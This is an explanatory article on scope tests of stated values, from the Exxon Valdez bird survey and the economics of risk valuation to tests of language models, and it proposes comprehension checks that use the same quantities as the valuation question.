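# Number comprehension checks in scope tests of language models

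## What a scope test measures and why the numbers must be checked

A scope test checks whether the value someone puts on an outcome grows with the size of the outcome. The tester states different amounts of the same good or harm, collects a value for each, and compares the values. Economists developed the test for surveys of people, and researchers now also run it on language models. In both settings the values often rise far less than the amounts, or do not rise at all, which economists call scope insensitivity. Flat answers have several possible causes, one of which is that the respondent never took in the numbers. A comprehension check tests for this with a question that has a right answer. It asks the respondent to compare or scale the same quantities that appear in the value question.

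### The bird study

The standard example comes from the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon faced a claim for damages, which might include the loss to people who would never visit that coast but cared about it. Contingent valuation is a survey method that prices such losses by asking people for their willingness to pay, the most they say they would give up to obtain a good or avoid a harm. Exxon funded a team at the Research Triangle Institute to find out whether the method gave sensible answers.

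Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in two malls about waterfowl that die each year in ponds of waste oil. A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise prices for households. The shoppers were asked the most their household would agree to pay each year for this. One group read that the netting would save about 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. Each questionnaire also gave its number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the region, the Central Flyway. The questionnaires were otherwise identical, and each respondent saw only one of the three numbers.

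| Birds saved per year | Share of the population, as worded | Mean offer | Median offer | Standard deviation | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | $80 | $25 | $187 | 288 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | $78 | $25 | $132 | 286 |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | $88 | $25 | $166 | 281 |

When the number of birds was a hundred times larger, the average offer rose by eight dollars and the median did not change. Desvousges wrote in the preface to the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In 1993 a panel of experts that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had set up to judge the method cited the bird study and required later surveys of this kind to pass a scope test.

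Two standard tests found no difference between the groups, but the true effect may not be zero. The offers varied widely, with standard deviations around twice the mean, and the team estimated that the groups would have needed to be at least twice as large for the differences in their main model to be statistically significant. The data do rule out anything close to a proportional rise, which would have increased the $80 to $8,000.

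### Scope elasticity

To compare results across studies with different goods and ranges, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the units. Scope elasticity is such a measure. It is the percentage change in stated value for a 1% change in quantity. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* that an elasticity of 0 means quantity has no effect on value, 1 means value changes in proportion to quantity, and 0.4 means a 10% improvement raises willingness to pay by 4%.

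On a graph with the logarithm of quantity along the bottom and the logarithm of value up the side, the elasticity is the slope of the line. For two points it is

$$E = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)}$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the quantities and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the values stated for them. The end points of the bird study give

$$E = \frac{\ln(88/80)}{\ln(200{,}000/2{,}000)} = \frac{0.095}{4.605} \approx 0.02$$

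At that elasticity, ten times as many birds raise the offer by about 5%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of formula. Dugstad and colleagues use a midpoint formula, which divides the change in value and the change in quantity each by the average of its two end points. Applied to the same end points, it gives about 0.05, more than double the logarithmic figure. A change divided by its midpoint can never exceed 2, so the formula understates how much the quantity grew when the number of birds rises a hundredfold. If value rose exactly as the square root of quantity, the logarithmic formula would give 0.5 over any range, while the midpoint formula would give 0.83 over a hundredfold range. Scope tests on language models often span several powers of ten, so the logarithmic formula is the sensible default for them.

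The elasticity also depends on which summary statistic someone chooses to report, though all three values from the bird study are tiny. The medians give an elasticity of exactly 0. Desvousges and colleagues also fitted two statistical models that adjust for the respondents' characteristics. Their linear model put the means for the smallest and largest groups at $59 and $71, an elasticity of 0.04. Their logarithmic model, which fitted the data less well, put the means at $81 and $123, an elasticity of 0.09.

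### Weak and strong sensitivity

Researchers who study what people would pay for safety use two standards for scope tests, and the results of the bird study meet neither. Weak sensitivity means that a larger amount gets a higher value, by any margin, so the elasticity is above 0. Strong sensitivity means that the value rises nearly in proportion to the amount, so the elasticity is close to 1.

For a good like waterfowl, economists disagree about how much more people should pay to protect a larger number, and paying the same amount can sometimes be correct. The prediction is clearer for small reductions in a person's own risk of death. Under the usual assumptions, someone should pay very nearly twice as much for twice the reduction. Surveys often fail this test too. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a review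 of 405 such studies in which fewer than 20% showed even weak sensitivity to the size of the reduction. It suggests that the shape of people's preferences between money and risk may keep their answers from rising much, or that people may have trouble understanding risks as small as 1 in 100,000.

The human evidence on this comprehension problem is mixed. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, gave 200 Swedish students a short test of reasoning and probability, then asked what they would pay to cut their risk of dying in a bus accident. Students with higher scores gave answers closer to proportional to the size of the risk reduction, which suggests that answers are flat partly because people mishandle the numbers. But Andersson and Svensson also report that an earlier study, by Hammitt and Graham, kept only the respondents who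 had answered one probability question correctly, and that this made no difference to the scope result. A single general question may be too crude a test of comprehension.

The bird study led to the same argument. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blamed the survey more than the respondents. It was a quick questionnaire that shoppers filled in by themselves, and it had those percentage labels. The step from 2,000 birds to 20,000 is tenfold in numerals, but the labels for the two differ only by the word "much". A respondent who remembered the label and forgot the numeral would have had very little to react to.

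Carson also reanalyzed the data after trimming the most extreme answers, and found that offers rose by about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the population saved, a statistically significant slope. This is modest evidence against calling the answers perfectly flat. Even the trimmed offers did not rise at every step, and Carson conceded that anyone who accepts evidence from a mall survey should probably count the study as evidence of insensitivity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch, two of the critics on the other side, held that people in these surveys pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that this satisfaction is much the same for a small cause as for a large one.

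The bird data can't show whether poor comprehension caused the failure, because none of the questionnaire's five parts tested comprehension. Desvousges and colleagues wrote that their study did not determine the cause.

### Why the question matters for language models

Part of the interest in scope tests of models comes from research on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare*, a piece from the organisation Eleos, lists the shape and strength of model preferences among its open questions. Animal welfare scientists have a similar problem with creatures that cannot describe what they want, so they look at whether an animal trades off one need against another flexibly. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) draws on that tradition to test models.

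Scope matters because a preference that doesn't change with how much is at stake is weak evidence of a value. If a model would give up as much to spare one victim as to spare a million, its answer may reflect little more than the fact that people usually call suffering bad.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models could score points by accepting a pain penalty whose intensity the prompt specified. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two others each showed at least one trade-off in which most answers switched once the pain or pleasure passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 prioritized avoiding pain over points at every intensity. All of these models are now old. A year later, *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested 48 pairings of a model with a category of trade-off. It found meaningfully coherent preferences in four of them (8.3%) and no detectable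 structure in 54.2%. A response that ignores intensity could mean that avoiding pain outranks points at any level, or that the model failed to interpret the intensity scale, so these results don't establish that most of the models had nothing resembling a value.

### An early test on GPT-3.5

An informal experiment from the early days of ChatGPT shows how little a scope result alone can establish. It used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is long out of date. The prompt described a company with a problem that affected X% of its workforce, where each affected employee lost the equivalent of one working day a week. The tester asked what percentage of revenue the company might reasonably spend on solving the problem, and requested a numerical range as a gut reaction, with no reasoning. The tester asked about a company's budget instead of using the usual question about birds to avoid asking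 the model for preferences it might not have.

Each value of X went into its own chat. The suggested spending did not rise in proportion to the share of staff affected. Above 25%, the model suggested the same budget every time, whether the problem affected a third of the workforce or all of it.

The tester then lifted the ban on reasoning, which changed the answers but did not make them scale with X. Explicitly asking the model to write out its reasoning first did not make them scale either, and the reasoning was often poor and did not always connect to the final figure. Making the problem much worse, so that affected employees could not work at all, left the answers almost identical, so they were insensitive to severity as well as to X. The answers scaled as expected only when the tester put all the questions into a single chat, starting from the lowest X and working up.

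This was a quick spreadsheet calculation, too rough to rely on for exact figures. Newer models still show the pattern. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that a model's ratings of how monetary gains and losses would feel rise much too slowly with the amount when it sees each amount alone, but almost linearly when it sees the amounts together.

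One possible explanation for the GPT-3.5 test's failure is that the model misread the numbers. It may have treated 30%, 60% and 90% all as "a large part of the staff", which would produce identical answers above some cut-off. Room to reason would not fix this if the reasoning started from the same vague reading, but putting the questions in a single chat would help because the model could compare each new percentage with the smaller ones before it.

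The same results also fit an application failure, in which the model can work out the quantity when asked but does not use it when it values the outcome. For example, the model might have been able to say that 80% is twice 40% and still have given a stock figure for what companies spend on staff problems. In that case, one would expect the final figure not to follow from the model's reasoning. In a single chat, the model's previous answer gives it a figure to scale up from.

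The result may instead be a valuation failure, in which the model could use the quantity in other tasks but its stated value did not change with the size of the problem as it should have. The single chat does not rule this out either, because a model can raise its answers step by step to stay consistent with the earlier conversation. The tester considered whether there might be good reasons not to scale the spending, since one software licence might fix the problem for everybody, but thought this unlikely because the model's stated reasons were so flawed. That inference is weak, because a model can give bad reasons for an answer that has a decent justification.

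The experiment included no question with a right answer. In a five-day week, a problem that takes one day from each of 25% of the staff uses 5% of the company's working time, and one that takes a day from all of the staff uses 20%. If the tester had asked for those two figures and got the same number twice, misreading would have been the obvious explanation. Correct figures would have made misreading much less likely without ruling out the other explanations.

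A tester can often fix misreading by rewriting the prompt, but until then the flat answers give no information about what the model values. An application failure warns that the model may also go wrong in other decisions where it has to act on an amount without being reminded to work it out. Only a valuation failure bears directly on the welfare researchers' question. All of these failures produce the same flat line on a graph, so further results are needed to tell them apart.

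## Setting the expected answer before the test

A flat result is a failure only if the answers should have risen. Before seeing any answers, the tester therefore needs to predict how much they should rise, because people with different predictions can read the same data in opposite ways.

In work sponsored by Exxon, Peter Diamond and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to protect one of three wilderness areas in the American West, which covered 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They tested whether the groups' answers differed in any way. The p-value, the chance of seeing differences at least this large if size had no effect, was 0.42, and they concluded that respondents had ignored the size of the area. Carson and a colleague reanalyzed the data to test a narrower prediction, that payments rise with acreage, and got a p-value of 0.01. A straight line through zero, the pattern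 expected if payments were proportional to acreage, fitted the answers adequately. The same data therefore supported both no response to size and a proportional response. The largest area was less than twice the size of the smallest, so the survey was poorly suited to deciding between them.

### Three standards

The least demanding prediction is that a whole is worth at least as much as any part of it. Cleaning up five lakes should never be worth less than cleaning up one of the five. This assumes only that cleaning up the other four does no harm, so the two values can be equal. The nearly flat offers in the bird study don't violate this prediction.

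Weak sensitivity rules out equal values, so it requires the further assumption that someone who already has the smaller amount still wants the rest. Carson points out that economists can assume this about people's tastes but cannot derive it from theory.

Strong sensitivity, or near-proportionality, is the hardest to justify. In a 2000 article reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency, James Hammitt of Harvard accepts that people should pay more for a greater environmental improvement but sees no clear way to say how much more is enough. Attempts to work out a figure have needed strong assumptions. According to Carson, Diamond's calculation for the bird study in effect assumed that people are indifferent between saving a number of birds from dying in oil and adding the same number to the population. Someone who particularly minds birds dying in oil would violate that assumption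 without having misunderstood anything.

Whitehead (2016) treats the plausible size of the rise as a question of economic as well as statistical significance, since a rise that is unlikely to be chance can still be too small to matter. One proposed test is the adding-up test, which requires the payments for the parts, bought one after another, to sum to the payment for the whole. Whitehead considers it flawed for this purpose.

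A scope elasticity of exactly 0 meets the part-and-whole standard and fails the other two. A tester who reports an elasticity of 0.1 as a failure has assumed a stronger standard than weak sensitivity and should be able to defend that standard.

### Why small risks call for proportional answers

The best defense of a proportional prediction concerns small changes in a person's own risk of death. Let $w$ be the person's wealth and $p$ the chance of dying during some period. Let $u_a(w)$ be the utility of that wealth if the person survives, and $u_d(w)$ its utility if the person dies, for instance as an inheritance for the family. Expected utility weights each by its probability:

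$$EU_0 = p\,u_d(w) + (1-p)\,u_a(w)$$

Now offer the person a reduction in risk of size $\Delta p$. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the payment that leaves expected utility exactly where it was:

$$(p-\Delta p)\,u_d(w-\mathrm{WTP}) + (1-p+\Delta p)\,u_a(w-\mathrm{WTP}) = EU_0$$

For a tiny reduction, the payment per unit of risk is

$$\mathrm{VSL} = \frac{u_a(w)-u_d(w)}{p\,u_d'(w)+(1-p)\,u_a'(w)}$$

which economists call the value per statistical life. The top line is the utility that survival adds. The bottom line is the utility the person can expect to lose by spending one more unit of money. If this rate stayed constant, payment would be exactly proportional to the risk reduction.

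The rate falls as the person buys more safety, but Hammitt shows why it falls very little. One reason it falls is the "dead-anyway effect". Somebody who will probably die has little use for savings and so pays more per unit of risk reduction, and the rate drops as survival becomes more likely. Even if money is worth nothing to the dead, the rate is multiplied by $(1-p)/(1-p+\Delta p)$, which is a drop of only about 0.005% for a risk reduction of 5 in 100,000.

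The other reason is that each payment leaves less money for the next. Theory puts no limit on this effect, so Hammitt turned to measurements, which suggest that a 1% fall in income lowers the rate by no more than about 1%. People would pay only a small share of their income for a small risk reduction, so this effect hardly matters either.

In a worked example, Andersson and Svensson set wealth at 100,000, $u_d(w)=\ln w$ and $u_a(w)=10+5\ln w$, and solve for the payment at two levels of baseline risk. In both cases the larger reduction is 2.5 times the smaller.

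| Baseline risk | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction | Payment for smaller | Payment for larger | Ratio of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 2,231 | 5,472 | 2.453 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 22.44 | 56.06 | 2.498 |

With these utilities, the equation for WTP has an exact solution:

$$-\ln\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WTP}}{w}\right) = \frac{\Delta p\,(10+4\ln w)}{5-4(p-\Delta p)}$$

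When the payment is a small share of wealth, the left side almost equals that share, and when the risks are small, the denominator on the right stays close to 5. The payment is then almost proportional to $\Delta p$. Computed this way, the low-risk ratio is 2.4995, which is closer to 2.5 than the published figure. In the high-risk case, the larger payment is more than 5% of the person's wealth, which lowers the ratio to 2.453 but still gives an elasticity of 0.98.

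A failure here lets whoever writes the survey change the estimated value of a life by choosing which risk reduction to ask about. If people would pay $500 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value per statistical life is $5 million. If they would pay the same $500 for a cut twice as large, it is $2.5 million.

The argument fails for large risks. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues use Russian roulette as an illustration. A rational player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, although both changes remove one bullet. A prompt that lowers the chance of death from 80% to 40% therefore gives no reason to expect a proportional answer.

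The argument also concerns a person's own risk, so it does not cover questions about harm to other people or animals. A proportional prediction about such harm depends on the ethical premise that every victim counts the same, however many there are. Many people would accept this premise for human deaths. Fewer would accept it for birds, since someone may care about the species and not about each animal, and none of the numbers in the bird study threatened the whole population.

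### When a flat answer is reasonable

In *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) surveyed property owners by telephone in northern Wisconsin, which then had about 200 wolves. They asked each owner for the most he or she would pay, once, into a fund to increase the number of wolves. The average was $42 for 300 wolves and $40 for 800.

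Many of these owners did not want 800 wolves, although on a graph this result looks just like the bird study's. In a questionnaire before the call, the owners' average satisfaction was 4.44 for 300 wolves and 3.48 for 800. One owner offered $500 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800, and explained that the larger number would turn the public against the animals. After a few such conversations, the team's economist remarked that these people weren't showing scope but weren't stupid.

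Other flat answers in the same survey were harder to justify. One respondent offered $100 to protect a single chain of lakes and $100 to protect all the lakes in two counties, explaining that $100 was the most the family would put into any such program. Equal offers are correct once a respondent reaches a budget limit, but this respondent added that the figure had nothing to do with what cleaning a lake would take, which sounds more like a standard donation. Averages can hide such answers. The mean offer for water quality rose from $107 for the chain to $260 for all the lakes, yet only 41% of respondents offered more for the larger area.

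Heberlein and colleagues conclude that passing a scope test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a survey's values to be valid. The wolf answers, at least, were predictable, because the satisfaction ratings came first and anyone who looked at them would have expected flat or falling payments.

Respondents may offer the same for both amounts because of satiation, meaning the smaller amount already provides everything they want. Sometimes the two amounts are in effect the same good. Carson imagines a habitat that shelters five endangered species. Some respondents read that buying it will protect all five, and others read that it will protect two. The second group may reason that the purchase saves all five anyway, and offer just as much as the first.

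Respondents may also disbelieve the larger number. Leiter and Pruckner (2006), in *Proportionality of Willingness to Pay to Small Risk Changes*, asked 1,005 residents of Tyrol, Austria, what they would pay each month to maintain the province's avalanche defenses. One group read that deaths would otherwise double, and another that they would quadruple, so the second group was paying to prevent an increase three times as large. The average offer rose only from €4.39 to €6.12. Quadrupling implied 64 deaths a year, but only 45 people had died in the worst winter of the previous decade. Leiter and Pruckner suspected that people familiar with avalanches had substituted a smaller figure.

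Their regressions fit this explanation. After they adjusted for personal characteristics, the larger risk raised payments by a factor of 1.41. When they let this effect vary with avalanche experience and attitudes, the factor was 2.91, close to the expected 3. But the 2.91 applies to a respondent with none of the traits that weakened the effect, and its margin of error runs from about 1.6 to 5.3. Excluding people who got a probability question wrong raised the 1.41 only to 1.48, so poor comprehension, at least as that question measured it, explained little of the shortfall.

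A tester can rule out most of these reasons by stating in the prompt that the larger program will deliver its full number and by setting a budget far above any sensible payment. It also helps to ask in a separate conversation whether the model prefers the larger amount at all. A respondent can still ignore a stated condition that seems unrealistic.

### Answer scales that run out of room

A rating scale can produce a flat line even when the respondent's values rise steadily. Suppose a model rates harm to 200 people at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its rating for 200,000 people cannot exceed 100, so a thousandfold increase in harm can raise the rating by two thirds at most. If $r$ is the rating for the smaller quantity and $R$ is the top of the scale, the highest elasticity the scale can record is

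$$E_{\max} = \frac{\ln(R/r)}{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)} = \frac{\ln(100/60)}{\ln(1{,}000)} \approx 0.07$$

Planning ahead would not solve the problem. To leave room for a proportional rise, the model would have to rate the smaller harm at 0.1, which rounds to zero on a scale of whole numbers.

Marks and Vollberg used a scale from −50 to +50 to measure feelings about gains and losses between £0.20 and £12. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash saw each sum alone, it rated gains of £2 or less at an average of 76% of the maximum and gains of £6 or more at nearly the maximum. The scale therefore left room for the larger gains to score only about a third higher than the small ones. This ceiling explains less about the ratings for losses, because large losses used only about half the available range and their ratings still grew much less than the sums did. Marks and Vollberg suggest trying unbounded scales next.

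Heberlein and colleagues preferred to ask people how much they would pay, with no upper limit, because a yes-or-no question about $50 would not show whether a person would also have agreed to $150. Andersson and Svensson warn that many people answer such open questions with zero, sometimes in protest, but they also cite a study of skin-cancer risk in which yes-or-no questions produced weak sensitivity and open questions did not.

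Another option is to infer the value from choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models travel dilemmas and fitted a statistical model to their choices. Such a model estimates how strongly the price and each feature affect the decision, and dividing a feature's effect by the price's effect gives an implied willingness to pay for that feature. The respondent never has to place anything on a scale. The prices offered still need to go high enough to change the respondent's mind, as they do in yes-or-no votes on a series of prices.

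### Water quality and six language models

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) used votes of this kind to run economists' tests on six models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took the text of a published survey about rivers and lakes in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee basins. The survey grades water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation.

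Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a cleanup that would require it to pay a yearly tax for five years. Alexander and Kling chose the role of adviser because an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, while a person who doesn't value a larger water cleanup more than a smaller one may have unusual tastes or limited patience.

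The cleanup took one of three forms: raising all water by one level, raising everything below Level 2 to Level 2, or raising everything below Level 3 to Level 3. It covered the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the whole study region, which was about 25 times larger and included the home. Alexander and Kling tested each of the nine combinations at ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 and at three household incomes, with ten independent votes each time. They collected 16,200 votes in total, two of them unreadable. They scored willingness to pay as the first tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes.

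The first round, in September 2026, was exploratory. Before the second round a week later, the researchers recorded their predictions about income and the larger region in version control, which dates every change.

The most basic prediction was that support should fall as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at a tax of $3,000. Support from Sonnet 5 and Terra fell as expected, to 0% and 8% at the highest tax. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the cleanup was far away but approved almost any tax when it was in the household's own watershed.

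The next test compared a whole with its part. Raising water to Level 2 provides all the benefits of raising it to Level 3 and more, so it should be worth at least as much. The models broke this rule only once, and that case was within the noise. They also valued the distant watershed below the home watershed in all 33 comparisons that could be scored.

The larger region was a harder test. The region includes the home watershed, so its cleanup should be worth at least as much. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the home watershed in five of eight comparisons. In the one statistically significant failure, at an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5's estimated value was $1,620 for the home watershed and $919 for the region.

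Alexander and Kling also fitted curves to the votes, which gives finer estimates. These are for an income of $75,000, in dollars per year, beside the averages from the original survey of people:

| Respondent | One level better: home | One level better: region | At least Level 2: home | At least Level 2: region | At least Level 3: home | At least Level 3: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 1,463 | 1,808 | 1,753 | 1,220 | 1,058 |
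| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 2,066 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 1,184 | 1,747 |
| GPT-4o | over 3,000 | 2,524 | no estimate | no estimate | 2,945 | 2,657 |
| People | 316 | 300 | 492 | 463 | 217 | 207 |

The passing models' estimates also changed little with the size of the region. Terra's largest measurable increase, from $1,184 to $1,747 for a region 25 times the size, is an elasticity of about 0.12. Sonnet 5's estimates fell slightly in two cases, though not significantly. People's values were also flat, which makes sense if they care mostly about water near home. Every respondent in the table would fail a proportional standard, but the newer models pass the part-and-whole standard.

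The $3,000 limit on the tax helped the models pass, because Alexander and Kling didn't score a comparison when a majority still voted yes at $3,000 for both cleanups. This excluded much of the data at the $200,000 income. In 69 comparisons within the limit, willingness to pay never fell as income rose.

Alexander and Kling report no comprehension check, so we can't tell from the failures whether a model misread the quantities. Sonnet 4.5 may have missed that the region contained the household's own watershed, which could make it fail even with perfect arithmetic. It may equally have understood the map but not used it when it voted. Passing is just as ambiguous, because a model could apply a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without considering the amount of water.

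Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rejected high taxes for the distant watershed, so they could read the tax figures and act on them. Misreading is therefore a poor explanation for why they approved nearly every tax closer to home. Haiku 4.5 never rejected a tax in the first round, but an earlier round had used an open question and a higher income of $100,000. There, the median of the highest tax it would accept ranged from $575 to $1,650, so it could evidently name a limit below $3,000. A habit of answering yes would explain the conflict, but Alexander and Kling had not yet tested for one by swapping the order of the options.

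No comparable evidence exists for the size of the cleanup. Asking which program improves more water, and whether the larger one includes the household's own water, would have provided some, because both questions have right answers.

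## Writing checks that test the same quantities

The simplest way to write a comprehension check is to copy the whole valuation prompt and replace its final question with one that has a right answer. The story, the numerals, the units and any instruction to answer immediately stay the same. The choice of new question depends on the tester's prediction.

In an example prompt, a health service treats 4 million patients a year, and a contaminated batch of medicine will give 200 of them three days of severe pain each. The model has to say how much the service should spend to prevent this. A second version is identical except that the batch will harm 200,000 patients.

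### A ladder of questions

| Skill | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Which batch harms more patients, one that harms 200 or one that harms 200,000? | The one that harms 200,000 |
| Finding the difference | How many more patients does the larger batch harm? | 199,800 |
| Finding the ratio | How many times as many patients does the larger batch harm? | 1,000 |
| Multiplying a rate by a number affected | How many patient-days of severe pain will the larger batch cause? | 600,000 |
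| Working out a percentage or converting a unit | What percentage of the service's patients will the larger batch harm? How many hours of pain will each have? | 5%; 72 |

If each version of the valuation item runs in its own conversation, the questions about comparison, difference and ratio must add a number that the original prompt left out. The questions about totals, percentages and units need only one version. When the numbers are long, a check that only asks the model to repeat them is also useful. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, miscopied a number in 4 of 100 sampled solutions to problems with numbers in the millions.

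Tests of human numeracy use similar items. The test in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a question about how many people out of 1,000 will get a disease if the chance is 10%. Some people make mistakes even when comparing risks. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites a finding that 20% of German and US participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk, and that almost 30% failed when the choices were 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

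A model that answers one of these questions correctly may still get another wrong. In *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025) gave 49 open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. In one pair, the first sentence gave the weight of a hoard as 285 kilograms and the second gave it as 285 grams. Models specialized in mathematics did better than their general-purpose counterparts at arithmetic, but not at comparing numbers or recognizing the same amount written in another form.

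Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found a possible reason in a small mathematical model. The model's internal states for the numbers 1 to 9 formed a similar pattern in every task, but different tasks mostly used separate parts of its internal space. This is only weak evidence about how a large model handles 200,000.

The tester only needs to ask about the quantities that the prediction assumes the model knows. A prediction of weak sensitivity assumes only that the model knows which harm is larger, while a prediction of strong sensitivity assumes that it knows the ratio. If the harm depends on both the number of patients and the days of pain, the model also needs to know the total.

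### Why "which is larger?" shows so little

The question "which is larger?" has the same answer for 200 and 200,000 as for 200 and 201. A model that knew only the order would have a reason to treat the larger harm as worse, but no basis for deciding how much worse. It could also order 200 and 200,000 just by counting digits.

A shopper in the bird study who remembered only the percentage labels could likewise have ranked the two larger programs correctly, but might have guessed that one saved two or three times as many birds as the other, when it actually saved ten times as many.

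Experiments on small models show how far rough cues can go. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In this example 110 is the larger numeral, but 1.2 m is the greater length. The team measured how close each comparison was with a margin:

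$$M = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numerals, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units in terms of a common base unit. With logarithms to base 10 and the metre as the base unit, the example gives

$$M = 2.04 - 0.08 - 2 - 0 = -0.04$$

The margin is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the first quantity to the second, so 200 patients against 200,000 gives −3. A negative margin means the second quantity is larger, and a margin near zero means the two are close.

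The team sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 groups by margin. Accuracy was high at large margins and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. The drop was clearest within 0.2 of zero, where the larger amount is less than about 1.6 times the smaller. All seven models showed this pattern for both weights and lengths. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder.

If a model converted both quantities to one unit and compared them exactly, its preference should follow the margin. Sasaki and colleagues tested this by fitting simple statistical models to Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences between metric lengths. The margin alone explained 69% of the variation, while two rules of thumb, which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit, together explained 82%. For close comparisons, the margin explained only 2% and the rules of thumb 76%. A model that converted exactly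 would still have preferred the larger side in these comparisons.

When the researchers altered the model's internal activity along directions that matched those two cues, its answers shifted accordingly. They don't claim to have identified the exact mechanism. These models also had to answer immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason often wrote out the correct conversion, though it sometimes skipped this step when one amount was obviously larger.

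Two amounts in the same unit that differ by a factor of a thousand are so easy to compare that even the crudest cue gives the right answer. If the valuation item uses mixed units, a harder check would pair the larger number with the smaller unit. For the contaminated medicine, the tester could ask whether three days or 60 hours of pain is longer.

### Number representations and actual performance

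Researchers can also examine how a model represents magnitudes internally. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that the internal states of the two main models studied, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, were spaced roughly logarithmically, so 10 and 100 were about as far apart as 100 and 1,000. This held in every layer of the main analysis and for durations and distances as well as plain numbers.

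The two models nevertheless differed in how well they could tell amounts apart. Cacioli asked them to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and estimated each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference needed to tell two amounts apart reliably. Llama's was 0.20, inside the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the estimate had an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the amounts than on their ratio. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, performed more like Llama.

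Even if a model's internal states have the right structure, a tester can't assume that the model comprehends the numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports accurate comparisons inside models whose stated answers were wrong.

Both main models scored no better than chance on durations and distances. Those questions mixed units, for example by comparing a year with 200 days, and the internal states for equal amounts in different units did not align. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened but never ran that version, so it is unclear whether the models were unable to convert the units or unable to compare the amounts. When a model fails a check with mixed units, the tester should repeat it in one unit.

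### Matching the numbers, wording and room to reason

Shrestha and colleagues show why a check should keep the original numbers. They replaced the numbers in 100 school word problems with larger ones, up to the millions, without changing the reasoning needed. Across nine models, the rate of mistakes in the reasoning itself rose by up to 14 percentage points with larger numbers, although GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. A check with small, convenient numbers could miss such mistakes.

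The models tested also made more arithmetic mistakes inside a story than in a bare sum. A model might get 36 × 6 right but go wrong when the 36 were Jack's apples. A bare sum can therefore overstate what the model was able to do in the valuation item. The tested models are older and mostly small, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones, but copying the valuation item's wording into the check takes no extra effort.

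A check should also present the amounts in the same form as the original task. Marks and Vollberg used sums from £0.20 to £12 in a gambling task and percentage gains and losses in a share-trading task. A ratio check for the gambling task could ask how many times as much £12 is as £0.20 (60). That check would show little about whether a model understands the amounts in the trading task, where the check should ask about percentages.

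A unit error can distort a result more than an ordinary arithmetic error. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five open-weight models. Mistral Small 4 solved 98% of one set of problems in standard units, but only 70% after Atta-Duncan restated the quantities in smaller units. It gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten. If a model read the larger amount in a scope test as a thousand times too small, that error alone could hide a thousandfold increase.

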